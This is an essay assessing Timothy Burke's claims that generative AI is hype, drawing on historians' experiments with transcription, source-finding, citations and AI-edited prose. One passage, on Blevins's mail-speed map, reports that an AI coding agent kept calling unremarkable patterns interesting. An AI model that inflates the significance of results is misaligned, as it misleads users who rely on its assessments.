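# Timothy Burke on generative AI in historical research and scholarly writing

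## Who Burke is, and his two answers on whether AI is hype

Timothy Burke is a professor of history at Swarthmore College, a small liberal arts college in Pennsylvania. His book *Lifebuoy Men, Lux Women* (1996), named after two brands of soap, is a study of consumption and cleanliness in modern Zimbabwe. According to his American Scientist author page, *Timothy Burke*, he also codirects the Aydelotte Foundation and wrote a book on cartoon culture with Kevin Burke. For years he kept a blog, Easily Distracted, then moved, as East noted in *Brutalizing academe*, to the newsletter platform Substack, where he writes Eight by Seven. The newsletter ranges from politics to cooking, but many pieces are about universities, and several of those deal with generative AI.

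Generative AI is software that produces text or images on request, after training on very large collections of both. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a user's typed request, or prompt. Historians can use LLMs to read old documents, search for sources or draft prose, but they disagree about whether they should.

In *Academia: Is AI Hype? (Yes)*, Burke asks whether generative AI is puffery that the big technology companies are pushing in a familiar way. He first answers yes, but limits that answer to the present moment and to the ways people are deploying AI. He promises a second answer later the same week, saying that he does not think AI is hype if the question is what it can do now and in the near future. This account of both answers is based on the first essay. The essay is undated, but a stored copy dates from April 2026,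 so the "current" AI in it is no later than that.

Burke confines himself to research, writing and image-making. He leaves out coding because he lacks the expertise, though he adds that people he trusts say AI writes code quickly and accurately if the prompts are good. He also leaves out specialised data analysis in science and industry, where he is convinced that some uses are not hype. That leaves the AI that most people meet, in writing, pictures and search. Its boosters, academics among them, praise it first for accuracy and then for making research more efficient, and Burke finds this hard to reconcile with how people actually use it. The last of his three arguments, that historians have no need to get through archives faster, concerns his own discipline, while the other two are about AI in general.

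### AI as a selling point

Burke first argues that AI mostly serves as a marketing hook. Burke, who has written a book about soap, compares it to the "special ingredients" that manufacturers put into foods, cosmetics and toothpaste, which did little to change how the product worked. Companies add AI to programs whose purpose has nothing to do with it, and whose users never asked for it. He does not need AI to hold a Zoom meeting or to read a student's essay as a PDF.

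Later in the essay he makes the stronger claim that the companies are desperate for AI to seem needed, and that by putting it everywhere they create "a simulation of that need". His reasoning seems to be that once every program has an AI button, the buttons themselves look like demand.

The weaker claim is easy to accept, although Burke supports it only with his own experience. The stronger one has to account for people who seek out AI unprompted. Barbaro Simovski (2026), in *Nearly Everyone in Academia is Using AI*, argues that academics use it far more than they admit, because moralising about AI gives them a reason to hide their use. Her example is Santiago Schnell, who resigned as provost of Dartmouth College after the student newspaper reported that he had used AI in his published work, including a newspaper opinion piece in which he deplored students' use of it. She attributes the resignation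 to his evasiveness and his failure to cooperate with an investigation, rather than to the AI use itself.

One case of secret use does not show that nearly everyone does it. Still, people don't hide their use of a feature that a vendor has forced on them, so secret use is evidence of demand that companies did not simulate. Someone can also rely on a chatbot and have no use for the assistant in their meeting software. Burke's complaint holds for bundled products, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of why people use AI at all.

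### Output that nobody checks

Burke's second argument starts from common uses of AI, including cheating on coursework, producing cheap disinformation, writing routine messages, and drafting legal briefs for people who want to save money on a lawyer. These users remind him of drivers who mistook cruise control for an autopilot and had accidents. The cruise control held the car's speed as designed, but the drivers had also trusted it to steer.

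In such settings, Burke says, AI "works" only approximately, and only because nobody looks hard at the output. His example is a course whose instructors must grade five hundred essays answering the same routine question. A model's essay passes because the graders cannot give any essay much attention. In a fair number of these cases, he thinks, the process that creates the need for AI was badly designed in the first place, and we might "almost" use AI to find such processes, as one uses a bloodhound to track a criminal. Where a current model can do the job, we should expect to find either an obstacle with little purpose or somebody collecting rents, meaning taking money for access to something without adding to it.

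That last step is the doubtful one. If poor output passes, somebody failed to check it, but the task may still have been worth doing. For example, a person who files a bad AI-written brief still needed a good one. Burke might reply that the lawyer's fee is the rent, which will sometimes be fair, but he doesn't make that argument.

Research funding, where AI has exposed real waste, fits his picture quite well. In *GenAI is not breaking academia. It highlights what was already broken* (2026), published by governance across borders, Leonhard Dobusch cites an older study of one funding round at Australia's medical research council. The round took about 550 working years of researchers' time, at 38 working days per new proposal, and 21 percent of proposals succeeded. The European Research Council's Starting Grants are even harder to win. In the 2026 call, 8.8 percent of 4,807 proposals were funded.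 For the 2027 call, applications jumped by 60.4 percent, to 7,710, and the projected success rate fell to 4.8 percent. Dobusch argues that funding was already a lottery, and that AI has removed the limit the labour of writing used to place on applications, though the totals alone are not enough to tell how much of the jump is due to AI. He would choose grants at least partly by lot and spare everyone the work.

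Peer review, in which scholars judge one another's papers before publication, is a harder case for Burke. Dobusch reports figures from the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions have risen 42 percent since the release of ChatGPT. AI-generated writing accounts for nearly all of the growth, and the quality of the writing has fallen. Detection software suggests that AI now has some part in more than 30 percent of the journal's reviews, and authors and editors find those reviews harder to act on. Dobusch has many complaints about peer review, but he also describes it as unpaid and underappreciated care work. Reviewers turn to AI because there are too many papers and too few people to read them. AI use was a sign of waste in the grant system, but here it is a sign that useful work is understaffed, so AI use alone can't show whether a task is wasteful.

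Burke applies similar reasoning to teaching in another undated essay, *Academia: The Questions Are Big! It's the Curricula That Got Small*, which responds to a 2025 white paper by T. J. Kalaitzidis of Brown University. Kalaitzidis argues that generative AI can fix what higher education broke. Burke doubts the fix but accepts the diagnosis. He says most professors used written assignments as "a wheel of pain" to make students do the reading. If all 750 students in an introductory class can hand their work to ChatGPT, he blames the class and its place in the curriculum. He also admits that his own remedies, such as more live discussion and a more open syllabus, are possible only in very small classes, which colleges like his can offer. This admission is important because a lecture for 750 may be poorly designed, but it is a cheap way to teach that many people, and a university that recognizes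 the problem may not have the money to fix it.

Burke thinks the old teaching methods were already in trouble and that AI has exposed this, but not everyone who dislikes the hype agrees. In *The AI Nuisance*, published by the American Association of University Professors, another historian treats ChatGPT as a nuisance to plan around when writing a syllabus. On this view, professors can keep largely the same methods and goals with a few adjustments.

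### The precedent of the 1990s

Burke ends by recalling that in the 1990s, a network of boosters, promoters and "institutional entrepreneurs" (people who advance inside an institution by championing something new) predicted that the intrinsic capabilities of digital technology would bring about political and economic utopias. He sees the same kind of network forming around AI and thinks it is serving the public just as badly.

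The comparison is more about the people who promote the technology than about the technology itself. The internet became enormously capable, but the prediction that its capabilities would by themselves produce a better politics and a fairer economy was wrong. Burke does not spell out this distinction, but it fits his plan to answer both yes and no on whether AI is hype.

Other critics choose harsher precedents. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues liken academia's acceptance of the AI industry's rhetoric to its earlier acceptance of the logic of the tobacco and petroleum industries. They even object to the phrase "generative AI", which Burke uses throughout, because they say it serves to dazzle and avoid scrutiny. The choice of precedent affects what one does next, since people learned to use the internet well but can't learn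 to smoke in a way that is good for them.

The parallel is rather weak evidence. Burke names none of the boosters, then or now, and Bachman, also an academic, reports the opposite impression in *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*. He often hears calls in academic circles to resist AI hype but meets little actual hype. Each is describing the people around him. Still, Hendrix (2026), in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, gives a plausible reason for the pattern to recur. Attracting trillions in investment takes hype, and the investment then produces more of it.

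### Hype about a tool that works

In the same week, Burke called AI hype and granted that it can do a great deal. The two answers are compatible if "hype" can mean more than one kind of exaggeration. A seller can overstate what a tool does, or overstate who needs it and for what. Burke mainly means the second kind. He holds that AI is most useful to people who already know a lot, so pressing it on beginners as a substitute for learning is hype even if the tool is excellent.

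Some of his allies make a much riskier claim. An open letter to Dutch universities, which In the Dark's *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia* (2026) summarises and endorses, states that these technologies "do not have the advertised capacities" and calls the models useless to academics. Even one good research result counts against that position, and historians now have one. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), the historian Humphries describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra who had made an anonymous sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William in 1808. Humphries had spent many hours on the question without success and expected the model to fail. It identified the artist in 22 minutes with minimal prompting. It also found a little-known source in a paper archive and correctly predicted that the document would confirm the identification.

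Burke's "yes" still holds in this case, since he never denied that models had this capability, and the man who asked the question knew the subject well. The case is a bigger problem for his bloodhound argument, which assumes that models are mediocre, so their success at a task suggests that nobody cares about it. Here a model succeeded at a task that a specialist cared about very much, and its answer held up when checked against a document.

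Burke also blurs his own distinction in one place. He answers the boosters' claim that AI is accurate by pointing to what people use it for, such as cheating and form letters. But a student can cheat with an accurate machine, so Burke would need examples of errors to answer that claim. The first essay has none, apart from the remark that some of these uses are ineffective.

His "right now" also matters because the models change quickly. In *No More Muddling Through*, Humphries recalls that in the fall of 2025 the best models wrote capable but boring papers, could not cite page numbers even when given the PDFs, and were unreliable with a web browser. A year later, he says, they could carry out the research process too. Blevins, in *Generative AI and History in 2025*, found that what many colleagues knew about AI was out of date within six or twelve months. This also affects the marketing argument,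 because a feature that added nothing to a program in 2025 may add something with a better model, though users still did not ask for it.

Burke's essay on curricula shows most clearly how much capability he grants AI. He rules out an LLM as a lifelong mentor, now or in any near future he can imagine. Yet he asked Claude for the ten most interesting questions to think about, then for an objection to each, and judged the results good enough to start students talking. Although he criticizes the use of AI as a marketing hook, he would be tempted to make what he calls "a deal with the devil" and use AI's marketability to sell universities on a first year of open-ended exploration.

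"Hype" may not be the right word for what worries Burke most. Blix and Glimmer, themselves critics of the industry, argue in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* that the word is dangerously inadequate for understanding what AI is doing. Burke's most serious charges seem to support them, because a product that did nothing could not cause the harm he fears. He fears that putting AI in every tool will cut short the learning people need in order to use it properly, and that AI slop, meaning low-quality machine-made text and images in bulk, will fill up databases and archives. He raised a similar worry in a January 2025 blog post, *The Simulcraprum*, which quotes his column from the same day against the "unconstrained, unmediated, unconsidered release" of these tools.

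## Reading sources: whether historians need AI's speed

Burke's third argument concerns historical research, which he says he knows well. Some academics recommend AI because it would help historians get through archives faster, and Burke replies that nobody asked for or needed this. His one paragraph on the subject makes two claims, and a reader can accept either without the other.

Burke argues that no great crisis requires historians to process more archival material faster. "Nothing depends on us doing so," he writes. He also argues that a historian keeps adjusting questions and interpretations while working through a document, so a machine that delivers "a single final meaning" has replaced the research instead of speeding it up. Burke calls this second point the more important one, and he is right. The lack of a crisis is a poor reason by itself to refuse help, but if historians do read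 this way, faster processing would be worth little even in a crisis.

A reader's comment below the essay adds that handwriting, pencilled notes and even the beeswax of old seals are open to interpretation. Burke's own claim about reading would apply equally to a scan.

An example in Heppler's *Generative AI and the Work of History* (2025) illustrates Burke's point, though it concerns reading other historians rather than archives. Heppler says Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can draft a historiographical essay (an account of what historians have written on a subject and how they differ) in about fifteen minutes, and that the result could plausibly pass as graduate-level work, but he calls it useless. When a professor assigned him such an essay for an independent study, the reading introduced him to environmental and urban history, changed his dissertation plans and led to his book on Silicon Valley.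 A chatbot's essay might have been just as good, but he would have kept his old topic. An experienced scholar who only wants an overview of a neighbouring field would lose less by using a chatbot.

### What ChatGPT left out of a testimony

Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, tested ChatGPT on documents that are hard to summarise. For a 2025 paper in *Rethinking History*, he gave it five testimonies that Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut. One came from Luisa D., who was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. ChatGPT's summary left out how her mother, as ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories* recounts, cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on the child's lips to relieve her thirst.

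Other failures were less clear-cut. Samuel W. remembered a German officer praising him for taking 25 lashes without a groan. ChatGPT could handle the facts but missed how strange the scene was. It also sorted the testimonies into themes such as "childhood in hiding", and students in Burzlaff's course praised how efficiently it did this. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, which carries the publisher's press release, quotes Burzlaff's view that such systems "excel at coherence but falter at contradiction".

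Burzlaff's test was small, covering five testimonies and one chatbot. Both accounts identify the tool only as ChatGPT, and any version he could have used for a 2025 paper is old by now. He caught a model choosing the wrong details, and a newer one might well keep the cut finger. That would not answer Burke, whose claim does not depend on models making mistakes. He argues that nobody can choose all the right details in advance, because historians find out what they are looking for partly by reading. Someone studying how children hid in forests might come to the cut finger and start asking what mothers did to keep them alive. Even a very good summary written for the original question could leave the cut finger out.

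The word "single" is the weak part of Burke's claim, since a user can ask a model for several readings and then argue with them. Burzlaff grants in the press release that AI can identify angles historians may not have considered. Burke himself has asked Claude for questions and for objections to those questions.

Burzlaff (2026), in *The gap between facts and understanding*, describes a newer case from his seminar. A survivor spoke of a reunion with her brother inside Auschwitz. The model, given only the transcript, flagged the moment as emotionally significant and treated it as comforting. A student who had watched the video knew that the survivor had seen her brother on his way to the gas chambers. Burzlaff had designed the course to produce such failures, so the case doesn't show how common they are. The model also lacked the video the student had seen, but a historian in a hurry would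 probably give it only the transcript too.

Burke does not conclude that historians should avoid AI. According to The Cornell Daily Sun's *AI Won't Replace the University* (2025), he barred students from writing with it in a fall course where they were meant to practise slow interpretation. But for the spring he planned a course in which students would have several models analyse testimonies, and would then criticise the results themselves.

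Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, reports a similar weakness with more routine records. For a year he has spent part of almost every working day reading the nineteenth-century logbooks of Havana's royal prison with an AI model. It reads the old handwriting quickly and, for the most part, accurately. When it fails, it usually leaves something out, such as a note in the margin or the brief line that records a prisoner's death, rather than inventing something. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reader can check an invented detail against the page but won't notice a missing one without going back to look for it. Sanjurjo is a historian of slavery, and officials wrote about his subjects mainly to control them, so one missing line may be a large part of what survives about a person.

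He still uses the model, and he reads alongside it. Burke's description of a meaning "dumped on our doorstep" does not fit this way of working. Burke's claim about reading is a good objection to replacing the historian's reading with a summary, but a much weaker objection to using a model to help with the handwriting.

### A map that was not worth the trouble

Historians spend some of their time with documents deciphering them before they can start interpreting. The historian Dan Cohen wanted to write about the emotions behind George Boole's mathematical logic, but first he had to get through hundreds of Boole's letters and notebooks, written in what he calls a "drifty scrawl". He remembers the monotony. Burke does not separate deciphering from interpreting. It is hard to believe that all the hours spent on documents are equally useful, though one could defend slow deciphering on the grounds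 that a person who copies out every line will at least see every line, including the ones that Sanjurjo's model skips.

A project that Cameron Blevins gave up because it would take too long is a good test of Burke's claim about speed. While researching his dissertation, Blevins found a four-page table in a 900-page government document. The table listed how long mail took to travel by rail in 1882 between roughly 130 American cities and twelve railroad hubs, and he wanted to turn it into a national map of how fast information moved. In *Bottlenecks, Side Quests, and the Calculus of Historical Research*, Blevins (2026) explains that getting the table into a spreadsheet would have taken time or money, and programming the map required a skill that few historians have. He doubted that the result would justify the effort, and the files sat on his computer for fourteen years.

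In early 2026 he tried again with two AI tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed at the transcription because it kept using conventional optical character recognition, which identifies characters with little regard to context. On a smudged table, such software can turn Montpelier into "lontpeller". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro uses patterns in language as well as the image, so it can infer that a garbled name under the heading for Vermont is probably Montpelier. It also reorganised the data, converting the table's 8 hours 55 minutes from Montpelier to Boston into 8.9167 hours in a separate spreadsheet row. Gemini processed the 1882 table in a few minutes, at an estimated cost of 34 cents.

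Claude Code did better with the map. Blevins described what he wanted in plain language, and five or six minutes later he had a working interactive version. He then added tables for later years and another scholar's dataset of historical railroad lines, without writing any code. The whole project took about half a dozen sessions of one to two hours, spread over a month.

Blevins used Claude Code to look for likely mistakes in the data and inspected some entries himself. He corrected 12 to 15 values in nearly 8,000 records, or less than 0.2 percent. But he says he did not rigorously analyze the error rate, so the true number of mistakes could be higher.

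The map showed Blevins nothing surprising. Mail became faster between 1882 and 1908, the Deep South and parts of the West lagged behind, and major new rail lines brought big gains in speed. Claude Code kept describing patterns as interesting, but he had enough experience to see that they weren't.

So Blevins did not need speed in Burke's sense, since nobody was waiting for the map. He says he always knew the project was technically possible, and anyone can copy out a table by hand. But a colleague who could not program would have needed a collaborator or a grant, so for many historians, AI's help with coding is more about ability than speed. For Blevins, AI mainly made it less risky to try something that might fail, because a dead end that would have taken him several weeks in 2012 took several hours.

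Burke's claim about speed still holds, since very little in history is urgent. But it matters less than it seems to, because historians still have to decide which sources deserve their time. When processing is slow, they decide partly by how much time and money a source would take, and long or messy sources go unread even if historians could ask good questions of them. Blevins adds that deep cuts to federal grants have made the shortage of time and money worse, which is the closest thing to the crisis that Burke says does not exist.

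The project has little bearing on Burke's claim about reading. A table of mail times has little meaning to revise, and Blevins asked Gemini for numbers rather than an interpretation. He did his revising afterwards, when he changed the map and looked at it again, and AI made that easier.

### Sorting and transcribing

Digital Humanities Now's *Can automation help make the humanities more human?* republishes part of a post in which the historian Benjamin Breen recommends two uses of AI for research. One is sorting large collections of public-domain sources and extracting information from them. For instance, a historian could ask a model to classify every demon and djinn in a book-length religious text in seventeenth-century Latin. The other is transcribing manuscripts, but only if the historians are trained in palaeography, the study of old handwriting, and can spot-check the results.

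Burke's claim about reading applies more to sorting than to transcription. Somebody has to decide what counts as a demon, and a historian who sees only the finished list will miss the passages that might have changed the categories. Breen seems aware of this, since he wants students to learn to analyse the biases in such data and the "negative space around it". For transcription, Sanjurjo's experience suggests that a spot-check should start from the manuscript page rather than the transcript, because a missing line leaves nothing in the transcript to check.

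Some documents make transcriptions easier to check. Humphries had GPT-6.2 Astra correct an 8,002-row transcription of a business daybook against 353 images of its pages. The model checked whether the quantities, prices and totals agreed; if they didn't, the transcription probably contained a mistake. This arithmetic can't reveal a misread name. The job took a few hours, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5 had done it as thoroughly.

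Speed can also lead historians to material they would not otherwise have looked at. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes using AI to build archival databases in days rather than months, which led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she did not know existed. She also found errors that she recognised only because she already knew the material. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* notes that the chatbots some archives now offer, such as Archibot at the European Parliament Archives, limit such discoveries because they can search only the documents the archive has chosen to digitise. If historians come to rely on these chatbots, undigitised material may get even less attention than it does now.

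### The Chabot case

GPT-6.2 Astra found the artist of the anonymous 1808 sketchbook despite that limit. The sketchbook, which Yale bought in 2020, has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours. Only three are dated, and thousands of people travelled the same route in the early nineteenth century.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) sets out the steps. The model found a diary entry of 6 June 1808 in which Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader, mentioned that the Viscount of Chabot was leaving for the interior. Chabot was a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army. The dates fitted, since one of the album's drawings shows the falls at what is now Ottawa on 8 June. The model then found a 2014 doctoral thesis with a footnote referring to a diary of Chabot's journey. The diary was on microfilm, with copies at Cleveland State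 University.

Humphries ordered copies. The handwriting and the route matched the captions in the sketchbook. On 18 June, at Fort St. Joseph, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch, and he described the view of the fort that appears in the book.

Humphries carried out the last step himself, and that step turned a good guess into a finding, so his claim that the model can research open historical problems from end to end is slightly generous. He gave the same problem to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary.

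Some readers objected that the case was not representative of what historians do. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) calls this an important criticism, since the result might then be an outlier. His main reply is that professional historians had worked on the same problem, by what he calls a remarkably similar process, so it was at least one type of work that historians do. Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, contacted him after the first post. Two years earlier, Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot while working on a museum exhibit, and Zettek had later found the diary too. They had put nothing online, so the model could not have looked up their answer.

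The coincidence also undercuts the claim in his first post that a human would be unlikely to replicate what the model did, since two people already had the answer.

Humphries also compares history with mathematics. When AI solved the first of the Erdős problems, a well-known collection of open questions, many mathematicians said that professionals did not really study such things. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Humphries admits there is no guarantee that the humanities will follow the same course. The parallel is most persuasive for historical questions that have a definite answer, because a document can confirm the result, much as a proof checker can in mathematics.

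His reply shows that attribution is real historical work, but not that it is typical. He had deliberately looked for an obscure but "bounded" problem, and the question of who drew a set of pictures has one right answer. On such a question a historian wants a single final meaning, so Burke's claim about reading is too broad. The model also did part of what Burke describes when it formed a hypothesis on limited evidence and then looked for a way to test it. But Burke's historian changes the question too, which never happened here. Somebody now has to read the diary, which runs to about 162 pages on life in Canada, and that reading will leave plenty of room for the question to change.

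Nobody needed the artist's name in 22 minutes, but Humphries thinks the pace will have enormous consequences because people and AI systems will increasingly work on the same problems and the AI will finish first. Zettek and Patterson had made the discovery first, but a blog post about a chatbot announced it online before they did, and Humphries wrote his second post partly to give them credit. If this becomes common, historians will have to hurry because other people are using AI. Burke could fairly object that the technology would then have created the need it is supposed to meet, but that wouldn't help a historian with two years of unpublished work.

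## Judging what AI writes: citations, prose and prior knowledge

Burke holds that the most useful work AI can do in research and writing "absolutely requires that you already know a great deal". Users need this knowledge to ask a model good questions and to judge its answers. His most serious complaint about the hype is that boosters are pressing AI on people who don't yet have that knowledge.

Burke points out that older research tools also required prior knowledge. A library's card catalogue was no use to someone who did not know what it was or what to look for in it. Google search, even at its best, worked best for people who knew enough to change their keywords and use the results of one search to refine the next. People build such knowledge slowly, by learning and making things themselves, and Burke thinks AI is cutting that process short. People who miss that process can't tell slop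 from knowledge, so they have to rely on whatever they get. Meanwhile, slop is likely to fill the databases and archives that everyone uses. He concludes that AI extends skills that take years of intensive effort to develop, and that it is a poor entry-level tool.

His essay on curricula helps explain why he doesn't expect beginners to pick up the knowledge by experimenting. He compares this to brain surgery, where nobody would open a skull, even a laboratory animal's, and tell a novice to see what the scalpel does. Without a vocabulary for the brain and its disorders, Burke says, the novice would need decades of trial and error. He is also wary of teaching students AI "literacy", a common remedy. Such courses can become fixed in the curriculum and go out of date, much as some media literacy teachers are in effect still teaching the internet of the 1990s.

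The card catalogue is an awkward comparison for him, though. Beginners regularly used catalogues and got better by using them, and later tools required less of them. Gilman, in *AI Is the Historiographical Wave of the Future*, recalls preparing in 1995 to spend a year in the library stacks, reading old journals to follow the shifting importance of a concept. JSTOR, a searchable database of journals, then appeared, and he calls it a miracle for a budding historian. In 2016 the historian Lara Putnam wrote that historians could now "find without knowing where to look", and she saw both achievements and dangers in this. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Poised to Rewrite History. Literally* traces such finding aids back to the library of Alexandria and warns that efficiency in scholarship always risks cutting corners.

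Catalogues and databases only led users to material they then had to read, whereas an LLM can supply the finished essay. Burke stresses how much AI resembles the older tools, but his fear for beginners depends on this difference.

Burke's essay on hype reports no test of a model on a scholarly task and does not mention invented references or flat prose. The closest he comes to a test is in his essay on curricula, for which he got a list of discussion questions from Claude (he gives no version). He could think of ways in which the questions were malformed or banal, but it hardly matters whether the model is right on a teaching task like that. It does matter for references and prose, and the evidence on those comes from other people.

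### Fabricated citations

A fabricated citation is a model's reference to a work that does not exist, or that does not say what the model claims. Truxal Library's *ChatGPT Makes Stuff Up*, a college library exhibit, calls the first kind "ghost citations" and explains that these tools work by calculating which word will come next. A model trained on many references can reproduce their usual form, with a surname, a year, a title and a journal that publishes on the subject. If a work is famous, the most likely words are often correct, because the training text contained that reference many times. On an obscure subject, the model can combine a likely surname with a likely title that nobody ever wrote. A model that can search the web can avoid this, though it may still misreport what it finds.

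Early results were bad. When asked for a 500-word essay with footnotes on why Dickinson College should change its name because John Dickinson was a slaveholder, ChatGPT wrote a reasonable-sounding one within seconds. Dickinson College's *Artificial Intelligence or Fake Intelligence* reports that the essay contained some mistakes, many platitudes and, far worse, fake sources. In *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*, the librarian Hannah Rozear describes a typical ChatGPT reference as "a word salad of a citation" that looks like a good one.

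A scholar who meets an unfamiliar reference wants to know whether the work exists, whether it says what the text claims, and whether it matters in its field. Beginners can check whether the work exists. In *Fact checking ChatGPT*, Hicks (2023) describes having students look up ChatGPT's claims and references in class and record the results in a spreadsheet. Many wrote afterwards that they no longer trusted ChatGPT as a source of information. Hicks planned to assign the checking as homework next time and keep about ten minutes of class for "tricky references", which suggests that some cases still need a teacher.

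Checking what a work says takes more knowledge. Anyone can confirm that a quotation is on page 212, but it is harder to see that the historian was summarising a view there in order to reject it. Judging whether the work matters is harder still. In *Teaching Writing and Research with AI*, a historian who is writing the life of a Danish immigrant and vagabond asked three LLMs for biographies of other vagabonds. He says the lists were a nice start, much like what a colleague would have suggested. ChatGPT's response also included the observation that most of this literature is about men, and a list of women. He could treat all this as advice because he knew what a colleague's list looks like, but a student might have taken it for the whole field.

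*I asked ChatGPT…* reports a worse experience with ChatGPT's research tool, which the author tried on the history of words and phrases. The tool invented things and covered only the surface of the available information, so checking its output took more work than starting from scratch. A beginner could have caught the inventions, but only someone who knew roughly how much there was to find could have seen how much the tool had missed.

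The tools have improved a lot since then. Humphries recalls that the papers from autumn 2025 had imperfect citations and made-up quotations. In August 2026 he gave an old assignment from his First World War course to Anthropic's Fable 5, running in Claude Cowork, a program that lets the model work with files and a web browser. His prompt was essentially "complete the assignment", followed by the text from the syllabus. He also gave the model six books he had written or edited and some of his articles, and limited its other sources to open-access journals and online archives that allow bots.

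Fable 5 prompted Humphries for the level of writing he wanted, then chose shell shock among Canadian soldiers because his folder supported that topic best. It read his work, looked at dozens of other papers, kept only a few, and followed the citation guide it found on his department's website. Humphries compared the block quotations with the originals and spot-checked the page numbers, and all those he checked were correct. He thought the writing was poor and the findings "pretty boilerplate", but he would have given the paper an A or A+.

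A spot check of one paper can't establish an error rate. Humphries was also unusually well placed to judge the paper because he had written some of its sources. A careful student could have checked the page numbers too, but would have struggled to see that the findings were boilerplate. He says the best models also require subscriptions of $100 to $200 a month, which many people don't have. Still, the models have improved a lot in a year, and fabricated citations are now a weak reason for an expert to avoid the best ones. The improvement has a drawback for beginners. Someone who finds three fake books in a bibliography learns to distrust the rest, but would get no such warning from one misused source among forty good ones.

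Fabricated citations also relate to Burke's fear about databases. Once a published article includes a false reference, other writers can copy it. Searching for the title, which is the easiest check, then becomes less reliable, because a student will find the work cited and may conclude that it exists.

Burke gives no example of an archive or database that slop has damaged. The best evidence of how much slop there is comes from popular history. Blevins describes a video channel that posted 286 AI-generated history videos in seven months, including "2 Hours of Life in the Gilded Age : 1880s America". Each one runs two to three hours and has drawn tens of thousands of views. Historians are unlikely to mistake these videos for sources, but Burke is worried about people who are not historians, and they make up most of the audience.

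### Flattened prose

A reader can't look up what an author meant the way they can look up a reference. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested how LLMs affect both the style and the meaning of people's writing.

They first asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 were light users, meaning the model generated less than 40 percent of their text, and 27 were heavy users. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings, and the meaning of their essays,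 resembled those of people without AI.

The 68.9 percent figure doesn't establish that the model made the essays neutral. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been more inclined to let it write the essay.

The second experiment avoids this problem because it starts from finished drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three small models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They compared the revisions using software that represents each text as a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' own did, and mostly in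 the same direction, while the students' revisions went in many directions. The shift was still large when the models were told to make minimal edits or to correct only the grammar.

The models also changed the vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means two texts use the same words equally often, most students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted meaning the least of the three, averaged 0.476 when asked for a general revision, and many of GPT-5 mini's versions scored above 0.7. Even with minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns, which took away much of the personal voice.

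One of their examples should worry historians. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer follows. It also deleted "perhaps". In historical writing, that word often marks where the evidence ends, so removing it changes the claim.

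Writers can catch the error in such a sentence by rereading it, if they had a definite view to begin with. This fits Burke's distinction between people who bring something to the tool and people who don't. A 2025 survey of young people by Picton and others, which Abdulhai and colleagues cite, also fits this distinction. Those who had enjoyed writing before they used AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who struggled with writing were more likely to adopt the text wholesale.

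Expertise does not guarantee, however, that people will judge a text for themselves. The third part of the study looked at peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference whose specialist reviewers are forbidden to generate reviews with AI. Detection software nevertheless classed 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same 9,000 papers and found that the AI reviews focused less on clarity and much more on whether others could reproduce the work. The AI reviews also gave higher scores. The abstract reports a difference of a full point, but the averages in the results, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by only 0.3. These reviewers presumably knew enough to judge a paper, and many of them let a model do it anyway. Burke's condition concerns what users know and does not address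 whether they will use that knowledge.

The three editing models were small, and the essays were short opinion pieces by students, so the figures may not apply to a historian working with a stronger model. Still, AI prose seems to have improved less than AI citation. Humphries found nothing wrong with the references he checked in Fable 5's paper, but he still thought the paper was badly written.

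### What the expert brings

Heppler considers AI-written historiography useless. In December 2025, he asked Claude for an essay to compare with one he had written as a student on "New Economies in the New American West". Claude did "a reasonable job" in about eight minutes, though Heppler did not assess whether the details were right. He objected that he would have read none of the books, so he could not claim to know them or say how they responded to one another.

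Burke told Claude which historians to cover. He knew their names because he had done the reading for his own essay, which mentions at least fourteen of them. A student new to the subject would have had no such list. The comparison therefore understates the advantage of an expert user, and Claude did a reasonable job partly because Burke had already done some of the work it was supposed to replace.

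Not every sceptic values that work as highly. Interrupted Thoughts, a newsletter whose author professes to hate big tech, concedes that ChatGPT and Claude are usually very good at finding sources, and calls the literature review laborious, tedious and not essential to critical thinking. That is probably true of many literature reviews, but Heppler's review changed the subject of his dissertation. Like him, a student deciding what to hand over to a model can't know beforehand whether a review will do that.

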